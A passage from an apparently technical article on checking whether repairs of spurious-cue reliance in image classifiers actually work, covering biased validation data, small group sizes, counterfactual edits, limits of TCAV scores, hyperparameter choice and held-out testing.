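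Evidence on fine-tuned language models is also mixed. In Goodfire's experiments with models of up to 70 billion parameters, repairs greatly reduced harmful answers but had little effect on most of the narrower habits.

### Checking a repair when the validation data are biased

Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy on biased validation data will tend to pick one that relies on the spurious cue. Choosing by accuracy averaged across groups avoids this only if each group has enough examples.

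In Delzer and Bender's study, each rare group had two validation images, so a single image could change average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that guesses at random in one of these groups will get both images right a quarter of the time. If developers try ten such models with independent errors, at least one has a 94% chance of getting both right. On the follicles, which had more validation images, the selected version of P-ClArC reached 76.6% on the test data, while a version with a different kind of concept vector would have reached 81.1%.

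About 100 examples per group are enough to estimate the group's accuracy to within roughly 10 percentage points. Halving that margin takes about 400 examples. When a group has few examples, it may be better to reserve them for testing the corrected model than to use them all in training.

If a group has no examples, developers can create some by adding the cue to pictures, removing it, or swapping it between classes. A repaired model should make the same prediction for the original and edited versions of a picture. Developers should make these edits with a different process from the one used for the repair, because a model can learn to ignore an artificial watermark and still react to real ones.

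Measuring the model's internal sensitivity to the cue is not enough to show that a correction worked. Dreyer and colleagues measured it with TCAV scores, where 0.5 means that the cue pushes the output up as often as down. One network corrected with RR-ClArC had a nearly ideal score of 0.49 on skin lesions, but its accuracy was 57.0% on pictures with the cue and 74.3% on pictures without it. The score doesn't measure how strongly the cue affects each prediction. It also uses the same concept vector as the correction, so it may miss any part of the cue that the vector doesn't capture.

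Some methods let users choose settings without unbiased validation data. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty is about as large as the usual loss. In their digit experiment, this gave the best test accuracy, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. For CFKD, Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactual pictures in which the teacher agrees that the correct answer has changed. This measure depends on a reliable teacher and realistic pictures. Delzer and Bender used it to select their CFKD models, including the one that did worse on the worst group in asymmetric Camelyon17.

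Developers who know nothing about the groups can still check accuracy separately for each class. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the best accuracy in its worst class works surprisingly well. But per-class accuracy can't reveal a failing group that makes up only a small part of its class.

Developers also need to compare the repaired model with one that had the same extra data and training time but no information about the cue. Otherwise, they may credit the repair with an improvement that any further training would have produced. The final test should use data from a source not used to train, repair or choose the model. If developers return to the test data after each failed attempt, they will gradually fit the model to those data too.
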